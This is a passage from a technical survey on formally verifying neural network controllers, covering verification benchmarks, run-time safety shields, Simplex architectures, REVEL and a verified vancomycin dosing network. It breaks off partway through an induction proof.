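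The overall rate is somewhat flattering, because 1,080 of the problems come from a single benchmark of small text classifiers, all of which α,β-CROWN solved. Without them, its rate is 91%. The benchmarks also differ greatly in size and difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
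| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| Power-grid operation | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 98.6% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

ACAS Xu belongs to the same family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems as ACAS X. Its benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, that take five numbers about two aircraft as input and recommend a turn. When researchers first verified these networks in 2017, the problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the networks sometimes give advice that the specification forbids. Each property concerns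 a single recommendation, so even proving all of them would not show that two aircraft stay apart.

Vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models to process images, remain difficult to verify. The networks in the benchmark have only two or three layers, and the verifier must prove that changing every colour value by up to 1/255 leaves the classification unchanged. The tool ACT is credited with solving all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result needs confirmation because the benchmark's designers removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so the benchmark may not reveal when a tool wrongly declares a property true. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

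Two benchmarks in the table concern closed loops. The safety-certificate benchmark covers common control tasks and combines the policy, the environment model and the certificate into a single network. The certificate's conditions must hold everywhere in a bounded state space. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. In 2019, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues had found network verifiers ineffective for runs of unlimited length. In the quadrotor benchmark, each problem covers one ring-shaped part of a stability proof. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, and the next-best tool solved nine. But a small network approximates the quadrotor's equations of motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

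The controller in the taxiing benchmark steers from camera images, and nobody can describe every possible view of a taxiway as a box of pixel values. The designers therefore placed an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading plus two numbers that vary the scene, and the verifier bounds the steering over ranges of these four inputs. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

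Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck none. When a tool reports that a property holds, it generally supplies no proof that a small independent program could check, the way Lean's kernel checks proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require such proofs. Until then, someone who relies on a network's certificate has to trust a large, complicated verifier, but can reduce the risk by running two unrelated ones.

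### Few state variables, and a way around the limit

Tools can handle a classifier with 150,528 inputs, while closed-loop benchmarks stop at six, because the classifier is verified over a much smaller region. The verifier considers only small changes to one image, and in some of the problems only a single pixel changes. A closed-loop certificate has to hold over the full range of states in which the agent might operate. A single linear bound is far too loose over such a large region, so the verifier has to divide the region into many boxes, and the number of boxes multiplies with each additional variable.

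Kong and colleagues measured this growth on a family of noisy systems that differ only in their number of variables. In each case, the certificate guarantees a 95% probability of success:

| State variables | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method had run out of memory with three variables. These calculations ran on a single desktop processor, and a faster computer would handle more than five variables, but only a few more. Jointly training a controller and a certificate worked with only three. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues had already used polynomial barriers to verify linear control programs for systems with up to 18 variables, although those systems had bounded disturbances instead of continuous random noise.

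One way to go further is to accept a weaker guarantee. Kong and colleagues also checked the four conditions at a million random states instead of on boxes, and adjusted the last layer of the certificate until all four held. For ten variables, this took 94 seconds. The check shows with near certainty that a randomly chosen state has at most a 0.013% chance of violating a condition. But an agent doesn't visit states at random, and its runs might regularly pass through a small region where a condition fails. The guarantee about its behaviour follows only if there is no such region.

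Another way is to exploit the structure of the system. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The method requires the system to be monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. In a suitable traffic model, for example, adding cars now never leaves fewer cars on any road a moment later. The unsafe set must also be upper-closed, meaning that if a state is unsafe, so is every state with equal or higher values. Traffic jams fit this condition because adding cars to a jammed road doesn't clear it.

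Under these conditions, checking one corner of a box is enough to verify the whole box. If the state with the highest values in the box leads to a safe next state, every other state in the box leads to one with equal or lower values, which is also safe. Alavi and colleagues train a neural barrier function that is itself monotone, so they can check its conditions at selected points on the boundaries of boxes. They prove that such a barrier exists whenever the system is safe, so requiring it to be monotone excludes no safe system. Under mild assumptions about how the boxes divide the space, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The method needs only a simulator and the knowledge that the system is monotone, not the system's equations.

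Many control tasks don't meet these conditions. The pendulum must not fall to either side, so its unsafe set isn't upper-closed. A neural policy can also destroy monotonicity. If it reacts to heavy traffic by sharply restricting the flow onto a road, more cars now may lead to fewer on that road later. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. However, the larger system may allow behaviour the original doesn't, so a proof may fail even if the original is safe.

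Memory makes neural policies harder to certify. A PID controller stores a few recent errors, which a verifier can treat as extra state variables. A recurrent neural network stores its memory in a hidden state that may have hundreds of numbers, and only some combinations of them can arise from a real sequence of observations. Marzari and colleagues explain that existing methods can't separate these combinations from the impossible ones, so the methods may report failures that could never happen or produce bounds too loose to be useful.

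### Real numbers and floating point

Most of these proofs treat a network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers. Szász and colleagues showed that the proofs may not hold on real hardware, which rounds the result of each floating-point operation. Even the order in which a processor adds the same numbers can change the result slightly.

This caused a problem for the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property. For example, the property that g(x) never falls below −0.5 is true, because −0.5 is the exact minimum. But x = 0.5 comes within any tolerance of violating it, so the judges could have accepted both a proof of the property and a counterexample to it.

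In 2026, the organisers changed the rule. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly within the specified region. The judges run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software, and the output must violate the property without any tolerance. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the judges don't use the result to declare another tool's proof wrong. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The judges' run also involves rounding, so a different processor or software version could give a different answer in borderline cases.

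The safest course for a developer is to prove the property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error. In a closed loop, the developer can instead treat the error in the policy's action as one more bounded disturbance in the environment model. Both methods require a reliable bound on the error for that particular network, because large weights can magnify a tiny rounding difference. Rounding errors can also affect the verifier's own calculations, since α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in floating point too. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but it is then slower than it would be on a graphics processor.

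## Verified shields around a neural policy

A developer can make an agent safe without analysing its network at all, by running the network together with a shield. A shield is a verified run-time check that replaces any action it can't show to be safe. Zhu and colleagues build shields from the two products of their search: a control program and the invariant that proves the program safe. At every step, the shield works as follows:

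1. Take the action that the network proposes for the current state.
2. Use the environment model to predict the next state.
3. If the predicted state lies in the invariant, carry out the network's action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the program's action.

Every run starts inside the invariant, which contains no unsafe state. At each step, the shield checks whether the network's action would keep the system inside the invariant. If it would, the shield allows the action. If not, the program acts instead, and its actions have been proven never to lead out of the invariant, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

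This argument uses no facts about the network, so it holds for a network of any size, including one that was badly trained or tampered with. People have to trust only the program, its invariant, the environment model and the code that runs the check.

### Simplex and shielding

Control engineers used this arrangement before neural policies became common. Crenshaw (2008) recounts that in 2001 Lui Sha described a system, known as the Simplex architecture, that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. It combines a complex, unverified controller, a simple safety controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

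The Simplex architecture was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and upgrading running systems safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *S3A* (2012) lists pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars among its early applications. The Boeing 777 has a similar design, with a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's.

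In one common switching test, which is the same as the shield's, the monitor predicts what would happen if the complex controller acted for one control interval and the safety controller took over from then on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The guarantee no longer applies if the monitor or the safety controller crashes or misses a control cycle.

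In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. They wanted a shield that guarantees safety but interferes as little as possible. The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent and correct unsafe choices.

A shield must act before the system reaches a state from which no action can keep it safe. In one published example, a car is heading for a cliff, and the shield must brake long before the edge. The same problem arises in the one-variable system x′ = x + 0.1(x + u), where the push u is limited to between −1 and 1 and any state with |x| > 2 is unsafe. From x = 1.5, the strongest inward push leads to 1.55, and the next one to 1.605. Even with the strongest push at every step, x passes 2 at the eighth step. The shield therefore has to keep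 |x| at or below 1, although the unsafe region starts at 2.

Alshiekh and colleagues find the states from which an agent can't guarantee safety by treating control as a game. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses how to respond, and the agent wins if the run never becomes unsafe. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in states from which it can always win. The standard way to compute these winning states is to start with all the safe states, remove any from which the environment can force the run out of the remaining set, and repeat until nothing changes.

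This requires a finite list of states. A continuous system first needs a simplified model that groups its states and allows everything the real system can do. Zhu and colleagues object that such models are usually either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse, and that building one automatically can take hours even with four variables. A polynomial invariant avoids the problem because a single inequality describes infinitely many states.

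### Permissiveness

A safe shield can still interfere far more than it needs to. In the earlier one-variable system, now without a limit on the push, the program u = −3x shrinks x by 20% at every step. If x = 0.5 and the network proposes u = 12, the next value of x would be 0.5 + 0.1 × 12.5 = 1.75.

The hand proof for this program used the invariant |x| ≤ 1. A shield built on it rejects the network's action, u = 12, which would lead to 1.75, and applies u = −1.5 instead, which leads to 0.4. But 1.75 is a safe state, and the program could have brought the system back from there. The set |x| ≤ 2 is also an invariant for the program. A shield built on this set accepts u = 12, and the run stays safe.

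A shield's permissiveness is how freely it lets the network act. At x = 0.5, the shield with the smaller invariant accepts any push from −15.5 to 4.5, while the one with the larger invariant accepts any push from −25.5 to 14.5. No safe shield could accept more, because a push outside the wider range leads directly to an unsafe state.

For systems with several variables, the solver rarely finds the largest possible invariant. A higher-degree polynomial can describe a larger invariant but takes longer to evaluate. When Zhu and colleagues raised the degree from four to eight for a self-driving car, interventions fell from 128,851 to 123,671, while the shield's running-time overhead rose from 7% to 27%. The same change for the pendulum cut interventions from 40,542 to 30,787 and raised the overhead only from 7.8% to 8.8%. These counts are far higher than in their main experiment, for reasons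 the paper doesn't give, so they are useful mainly for comparing the two degrees.

Permissiveness is harder to define when the specification allows a small probability of failure. Suppose an agent may fail in at most 1% of runs. A shield that accepts any action with a 1% risk is not safe enough, because the total risk can reach 63% after 100 such actions. The shield has to account for risk over the whole run, so whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the agent does later. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares shields for this setting by the proportion of actions they allow.

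### Fifteen systems with a shield

Zhu and colleagues tested their shields on 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The failures in the table are those of the network without a shield. The last two columns give the average number of steps to reach a steady state, first for the shielded network and then for the program alone.

| System | Failures | Interventions | Overhead | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
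|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0 | 0 | 3.4% | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| DC motor | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Tape drive | 0 | 0 | 2.6% | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Magnetic pointer | 0 | 0 | 2.9% | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Suspension | 0 | 0 | 8.7% | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Blood glucose | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 2,464 | 2,599 |
| Data-centre cooling | 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
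| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375 | 644 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The shields prevented every failure. On seven systems they never intervened, because none of the network's actions would have taken the system outside the invariant. A developer who relied on testing would have got the same result on those systems and avoided the shield's overhead, but would have had no guarantee of safety.

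Interventions were rare on most of the other systems. The pendulum's shield replaced 65 of five million actions, slightly more than one per failure prevented. The exception was the oscillator, whose network failed in more than a third of the runs and had almost 2% of its actions replaced by the shield. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision and the rest were unnecessary.

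The shielded network reached a steady state sooner than the program on all 15 systems, and almost three times as fast on cart-pole. A program can therefore be good enough to guarantee safety but still perform worse than the shielded network when it controls the system alone. The table doesn't show how much the shield slowed the network down, because it has no times for the network alone.

### Cheaper checks

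Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, replaced the polynomial with a much simpler test. Their tool, Aegis, finds a safe linear control law and compares its action with the network's. If the two differ by more than a threshold λ, the shield applies the linear law's action. For a quadcopter with state variables η and ω, the whole shield is:

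```
k ← −0.48η − 1.29ω
if |network's action − k| > 0.59 then k
else network's action
```

Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the method of Zhu and colleagues on eight control systems. Without a shield, the networks failed in an average of 79 runs out of 1,000. With either kind of shield, they never failed. The Aegis shields added less than half as much running time as Zhu's, needed about a quarter of the memory, and intervened 313 times on average, compared with 473. They took 112 seconds to construct, compared with 337.

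The test is simpler partly because Aegis omits part of the proof. It verifies the linear law, using a linear approximation of the system, but sets λ by running simulations and looking for a value that gives no failures and few needless interventions. The one-variable system shows what a proof would involve. If the shield accepts any push within λ of −3x, the next state is x′ = 0.8x + 0.1d, where d is the difference between the push and −3x and lies between −λ and λ. From any state with |x| ≤ 2, the next state is at most 1.6 + 0.1λ in size, which stays within the limit if λ is at most 4. With λ = 5, a network that always chose d = 5 would push x towards 2.5. The network might never do that in simulation, so tuning could still settle on 5.

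When Shi and colleagues chose λ at random, the systems failed in 117 of 1,000 runs, more than they did without a shield. Switching between two controllers can create failures that neither would cause by itself, unless a proof covers the switching.

Shi and colleagues also measured the slowdown, which the table above omits. The networks alone reached a steady state in 13.3 steps on average, the shielded networks in 23.6 and the shield's linear law in 25.1. The shield removed most of the networks' speed advantage. This is surprising because the shield intervened only about once in every three runs, and they don't explain it beyond noting that safety involves a tradeoff.

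Running a network verifier first can also reduce interference. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) certifies the regions of the input space where the network's actions are always safe. The shield passes actions in those regions through unchanged and checks only the rest. In robot navigation tasks, this produced no violations and few overrides. The number of overrides depended on both the size of the certified region and how often the robot entered the uncertified part and proposed an unsafe action there. The indoor task could therefore have a smaller certified region than the outdoor one and still need fewer overrides.

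A shield also repeats its work each time the same problem recurs. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares shielding with repairing the safety certificate once for each new obstacle. In one configuration, 200 runs took 573 seconds with a shield and 96 seconds with the repair, including the time to make it. The success rate was 97% with the shield and 100% with the repair. Repair makes most sense for obstacles that stay in place, because the time it takes is spread over many runs.

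### The largest shielded systems

The largest verified shield in the published work appears to be the one in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021). It covers a system with 896 state variables, and finding and verifying the shield took about 49 minutes on average. With 1,792 variables, the software exceeded its one-hour limit.

Their method relies on the system being linear, because software can then compute the range of possible states at each step under linear control by multiplying matrices, without searching for a barrier. The method builds a set of linear controllers and looks for a schedule that switches between them, typically every 100 steps, and keeps that range out of the unsafe region. In tests on 20 of these benchmarks, the earlier tool from Zhu and colleagues failed to find a verified controller within an hour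 on 13.

The shield can be permissive because Xiong and Jagannathan verify the controllers against more random disturbance than the real system has. The network may deviate from the verified controller as long as the effect of its deviation, together with the real disturbance, stays within the verified amount. The same reasoning shows that λ ≤ 4 is safe in the one-variable system.

The 896-variable system consists of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, each with its own random offset, which is probably easier than one machine with 896 interacting variables. The guarantee covers only 1,000 steps. Xiong and Jagannathan trained and shielded neural networks only on systems with up to 224 variables, because reinforcement learning couldn't find reasonable policies for the larger ones within an hour. None of the shielded networks violated the specification. Shi and colleagues write that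 the method occasionally lets unsafe commands through, but they give no figures and left it out of their experiments.

Shields based on polynomial invariants cover runs of unlimited length and some nonlinear systems. The largest example here is the 18-variable oscillator. Marzari and colleagues judge that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small tasks with discrete states. That understates the work on continuous systems, but it is fair for tasks such as walking, where a robot's feet repeatedly hit the ground. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) calls finding large enough invariants for such systems an open challenge.

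### When the model is wrong

A shield predicts the next state from the environment model. If the model is wrong, the shield may accept a dangerous action, and the program's replacement action may be dangerous too.

The usual remedy is to allow for a bounded error. Suppose an unknown disturbance of up to δ is added to the next state of the one-variable system. From the edge of the invariant |x| ≤ 2, the program moves the system to a state of size at most 1.6 + δ, so the invariant still holds if δ is at most 0.4. The shield must also accept only actions whose predicted next state is at most 2 − δ in size, which makes it more restrictive as δ grows. With δ = 0.1, the limit is 1.9 and the shield still accepts the push from 0.5 to 1.75, but with δ = 0.3, the limit falls to 1.7 and the shield rejects that push.

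Someone has to choose δ. For the lane-keeping task, Zhu and colleagues treat the curvature of the road as a disturbance, and engineers can look up how sharply roads bend. For other disturbances, Zhu and colleagues assume that software can estimate tight bounds during operation by fitting a normal distribution to observations. But a normal distribution is unbounded, so any bound taken from it will occasionally be exceeded, and a proof that depends on the bound won't hold when that happens.

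If the environment changes in a known way, a developer can build a new shield and keep the network. Zhu and colleagues made a pendulum 0.3 kg heavier than the one its network had trained on, and the network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. They built a new shield in under ten minutes, less than half the time it takes to train a network of that size, and it prevented all the failures with about nine interventions per run. When they added an obstacle to the self-driving task, a new shield again prevented every failure, but it intervened about 108 times per run. They don't report how the old shields performed in the changed environments, so these results don't show what happens when nobody notices the change.

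A developer without equations for a system can learn a model from data. Aegis estimates a linear model by slightly changing the state and the action and observing the effect. Its predictions had a mean squared error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ over runs of 5,000 steps, but these systems usually settle within a few dozen steps, so the average mostly reflects accuracy near the resting state. A linear approximation is least accurate far from that state, where a shield is most needed.

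The recovery-based method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, so its shield can be more cautious where data are scarce. Its guarantee is probabilistic, at 98% in the reported experiments. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single model with a set of possible models. Its shield bounds the probability of a violation under the worst of them, so the guarantee holds as long as the set includes the real environment.

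The agent can also test the model as it runs, with a monitor like the one Platzer recommends. Dalrymple wants such monitors to check the safety proof's assumptions in particular. In the one-variable system, the program's push at x = 0.5 should lead to 0.4. If the disturbance is supposed to be at most 0.1 and the next reading is 0.55, an assumption is false, and the monitor can raise the alarm while the state is still safe.

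A shield may also intervene too late if its model is wrong. Suppose an unmodelled gust adds 0.5 to the next state just after the shield has accepted an action that takes the system to the upper edge of its invariant. If the invariant is |x| ≤ 1, the system ends up at 1.5, which is still safe, but if it is |x| ≤ 2, the system ends up at 2.5, which is unsafe. The more permissive shield is better if the model is right, but the less permissive one leaves more time to react if the model is wrong.

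Once the alarm goes off, the program's own proof is in doubt, because it relies on the same model. The backup policy Dalrymple proposed would be useful then, because its guarantee is broader.

### When the state is misread

Suppose a faulty sensor reports x = 0.5 when x is really 1.8, and the network proposes u = 4. The shield correctly calculates a next state of 0.95 from the false reading and accepts the action, even with the smaller invariant. The real next state is 2.38, which is unsafe.

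A small, bounded sensor error is easy to handle because the developer can treat it as another disturbance. In the one-variable system, an error of up to 0.1 in x changes the predicted next state by up to 0.11, so the shield needs an extra margin of 0.11. The program also receives the wrong reading, so its proof has to allow for the error.

When the agent can't observe part of the state, a shield can track every state consistent with the observations so far and accept an action only if it is safe in all of them. The number of possible states can grow quickly. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the work by modelling the safety requirements in parts. Its agents stayed safe in environments a hundred times larger than other leading model-based methods could handle. The method still requires a model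 of how observations relate to states, which is hard to write for a camera.

### When there is no safe backup

The shield's guarantee applies only while the system is inside the invariant. If the agent starts outside it, or a disturbance pushes the system out, the program may have no safe action. For example, with the push limited to between −1 and 1, no controller can keep the one-variable system safe if it starts at x = 1.5.

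For some machines, it is also hard to define a safe backup. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that safety controllers typically halt the machine or perform other basic safe operations. Halting works almost anywhere for a slow ground robot, but not for an aeroplane in mid-air. If the only verified backup covers a small region, the shield has to keep the agent there. In one experiment with recovery-based shielding, the shield intervened at every step, so the neural policy contributed nothing, even though the system stayed perfectly safe and earned the full reward for staying healthy.

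The same paper shows that shielding can reduce reward much more on some tasks than on others. On the basic cart-pole task, three shielded agents all earned the maximum reward of 200 without a violation. On a second cart-pole task, they again had no violations but earned only 31 to 65. Two agents that learned under safety constraints without a shield earned 152 and 171, and were safe in 98% and 81% of cases.

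One alternative is to verify a plan during operation instead of proving in advance that the backup always works. The agent keeps a short, already checked sequence of actions that ends in a safe state. It accepts the network's next action only if it can find and check a new sequence from the resulting state. If it can't, it follows the old one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs that can revert to the most recent safe trajectory in this way.

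Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that run-time checks can replace the proof of the backup controller, so the backup can be a neural network too. In one case study, neural networks fly groups of simulated F-16 fighter jets, and the architecture provably prevents collisions even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands. The architecture requires more computation at every step, and the agent still needs a first plan before it starts.

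### When the network keeps pushing

A shield corrects an action without changing the network that proposed it. Suppose a faulty network proposes u = 12 in every state of the one-variable system. From x = 0.5, the shield with the larger invariant allows the first action, which moves x to 1.75. It then replaces the network's action with the program's four times in a row, bringing x down to 0.72. The shield then allows u = 12 again, and x jumps to 1.99. This pattern continues indefinitely, so the system stays safe but never settles.

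Similarly, the eight-car platoon's shield intervened 1,080 times to prevent 40 failures, an average of 27 interventions per failure. Zhu and colleagues observed that after each correction, the network proposed another unsafe action at the next step, until several corrections had brought the cars to a state it could handle. Every state in which the shield intervened was truly unsafe, so the fault lay in the network, and a more permissive shield wouldn't have helped.

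In the traditional Simplex architecture, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. This ends the conflict between the two controllers, but it also gives up the network's better performance after a single mistake. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) return control to the network when it is safe to do so, and retrain the network during operation on situations where it proposed an unsafe action. They tested this on a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and on a neural controller for an artificial pancreas. A developer can also train the network with the shield in place from the start. Retraining changes the network's weights, which would invalidate a certificate for the network itself, but the shield needs no new proof because its guarantee doesn't depend on the weights.

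## Networks built into a verified design

A shield finished before training may be far more cautious than necessary and so prevent the network from trying better actions. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a method that improves the shield along with the network. REVEL also keeps the agent safe during training, when a network learning by trial and error makes most of its mistakes.

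### Improving a program and a network together

A REVEL policy consists of a network f behind a shield, which is made of a program g and an inductive invariant φ that proves g safe. The environment model returns a set of possible next states instead of a single prediction, and the shield accepts the network's action only if all of them lie in φ. The developer supplies the model and a first program with its proof. Training then repeats three steps:

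1. Lift: train a network to imitate the program, and use it as f.
2. Update: improve f by gradient descent with the shield active, leaving g and φ alone.
3. Project: find a provably safe program that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible, and a new invariant for it. Return to step 1 with this program.

PROPEL also alternates between networks and programs, but without a safety requirement. In REVEL, both f and g are learned. As with any shield, the safety proof holds for any f, so the policy stays safe even if the network imitates the program badly in step 1 or gets worse in step 2.

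The verifier therefore never has to analyse a network. Verifying a network in every round would have been impractical in 2020, when leading tools could not verify even one of the benchmark networks within half an hour.

The projection is the hardest step. REVEL's programs divide the state space into regions and apply a linear formula in each. To refine a program, the software splits a region in two and fits a new formula to each half. Every formula has to imitate the network and be safe. In the one-variable system from the hand proof, x′ = x + 0.1(x + u), the program u = −kx is safe for k between 1 and 21. If the closest imitation of the network had k = 0.8, the projection would return k = 1, the nearest safe value.

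For larger systems, computing the whole range of safe coefficients is intractable, so the software verifies a small box of coefficients around the current ones. It adjusts the coefficients to improve the imitation, moves them back into the box if they have left it, and then verifies a new box around them.

The projection loses whatever the network has learned that a safe program of this form can't express. The next network starts as an imitation of the new program, so it lacks this too. Only the last network avoids this loss, because REVEL returns it, with its shield, as the final policy.

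Anderson and colleagues proved an error bound for the sequence of programs. It equals PROPEL's bound plus a term proportional to the probability that the shield intervenes. When the program acts in the network's place, the result contains no information about how to improve the network. The bound assumes, as PROPEL's does, that the cost is a convex function of the policy.

### REVEL's results

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated tasks, including driving under a speed limit, steering around obstacles and following another car. They compared it with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected amount of unsafe behaviour below a limit, and with DDPG, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, with a penalty for violations. CPO and DDPG each violated the safety requirement on eight of the ten tasks, while REVEL provably had no violations on any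 task. On the pendulum task, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per training run.

REVEL achieved lower costs than CPO on four tasks and slightly higher costs on two. It matched or beat DDPG on seven. The experiments also compared REVEL with earlier verified exploration, using a version that never updates the initial shield. REVEL beat this version on four tasks, two by a wide margin. In the car-following task, the version with the fixed shield braked early. REVEL closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a crash, while CPO and DDPG both crashed.

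The comparison with CPO isn't quite fair, because REVEL started with a safe program and a hand-built model of each environment, while CPO had to learn what was dangerous. REVEL's proofs also covered only a fixed number of steps.

REVEL builds only five new shields per run, but building them took 87% of the training time on average across eight of the tasks. On a noisy two-dimensional driving task, building the shields took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network.

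Later versions need less prior knowledge but give weaker guarantees. *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023) describes SPICE, which learns the environment model from data and is safe only with high probability. On four tasks, it had 15 to 64 total violations during training, compared with 78 to 1,077 for CPO. Another version, MSSC, also replaces the program with a network. It had 0 to 33 violations, nearly all before it learned its first model. It could also handle a more complex task on which SPICE found no safe actions, but no part of MSSC's shield is a program that a verifier can check.

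### Deriving a contract from a safety proof

A developer can avoid run-time interventions by working out what the network must do for the whole system to be safe, then verifying that the network does it. This requirement is called a contract, and it takes the same form as a function's specification.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives the contract from an existing proof. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts with a control envelope, a rule that allows a range of actions in each state. For a car following another, the envelope always allows full braking but allows other accelerations only under certain conditions. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can prove that any policy that stays within the envelope is safe indefinitely.

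Software then turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the allowed actions. The contract requires the network's action to satisfy this formula in every state of the invariant. The network may be trained in any way. If a network verifier proves the contract, the envelope's safety proof applies to the closed loop.

These contracts usually contain polynomials, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote software that splits each contract into many linear questions and checks any apparent counterexample against the original polynomials. The software produced about 19,000 questions for their aircraft example, where a simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

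The example concerned eight cases of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for each previous piece of advice to the pilot. Each network has 270 hidden units. With the other aircraft in level flight, the software proved the networks safe in two cases, in about 20 minutes each. In the other six, it found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of inputs where the advice was unsafe. In one, the advice changed from climbing to descending, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. The two cases proved safe for level flight also had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

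A network that steers a simulated Zeppelin through random winds also performed very well on average in tests, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because it couldn't cope with some unlikely gusts. A developer can at least use the failing regions to decide where to retrain the network or use a fallback controller.

### Vancomycert: a dosing network inside a theorem

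Vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, may fail to cure the patient if the dose is too low and can damage the kidneys if it is too high. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) built a neural policy that chooses a dose every 12 hours and proved that it never raises the drug's concentration in the blood above a limit, C_safe.

The network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Its inputs are the current concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It learned from 50 simulated patients treated by a rule-based controller.

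The environment model treats the body as a single compartment. A dose D raises the concentration t hours later by

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates it, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. This contribution rises to a peak and then declines. The height of the peak is D × p, where p depends only on the patient's three constants.

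Suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres. A dose of 500 mg then adds at most 7.7 mg per litre, after about two and a half hours. If the limit is 20 mg per litre and the current concentration is 12, this dose is safe. A dose of 600 mg would add up to 9.3, which could push the concentration over the limit.

The contract generalises this calculation. If c is the current concentration and N is the dose that the network chooses, then

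c + p × N ≤ C_safe

must hold for every c from 0 to C_safe. It must also hold for every temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C, every age from 18 to 89, every weight from 50 to 100 kg, and white cell counts in a similarly bounded range. The exponentials appear only in the constant p, so the contract is linear in the network's input and output. The network verifier Marabou can therefore check it.

Vehicle, a language for writing specifications of networks, connects the contract to the larger proof. From a single specification, it produces the queries for Marabou and a matching statement for Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. Rocq accepts the contract as an axiom, without examining the network's weights.

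The theorem in Rocq covers any number of doses. Its proof is by induction:

1. When it is time for a dose, suppose the concentration c is at or below the limit.
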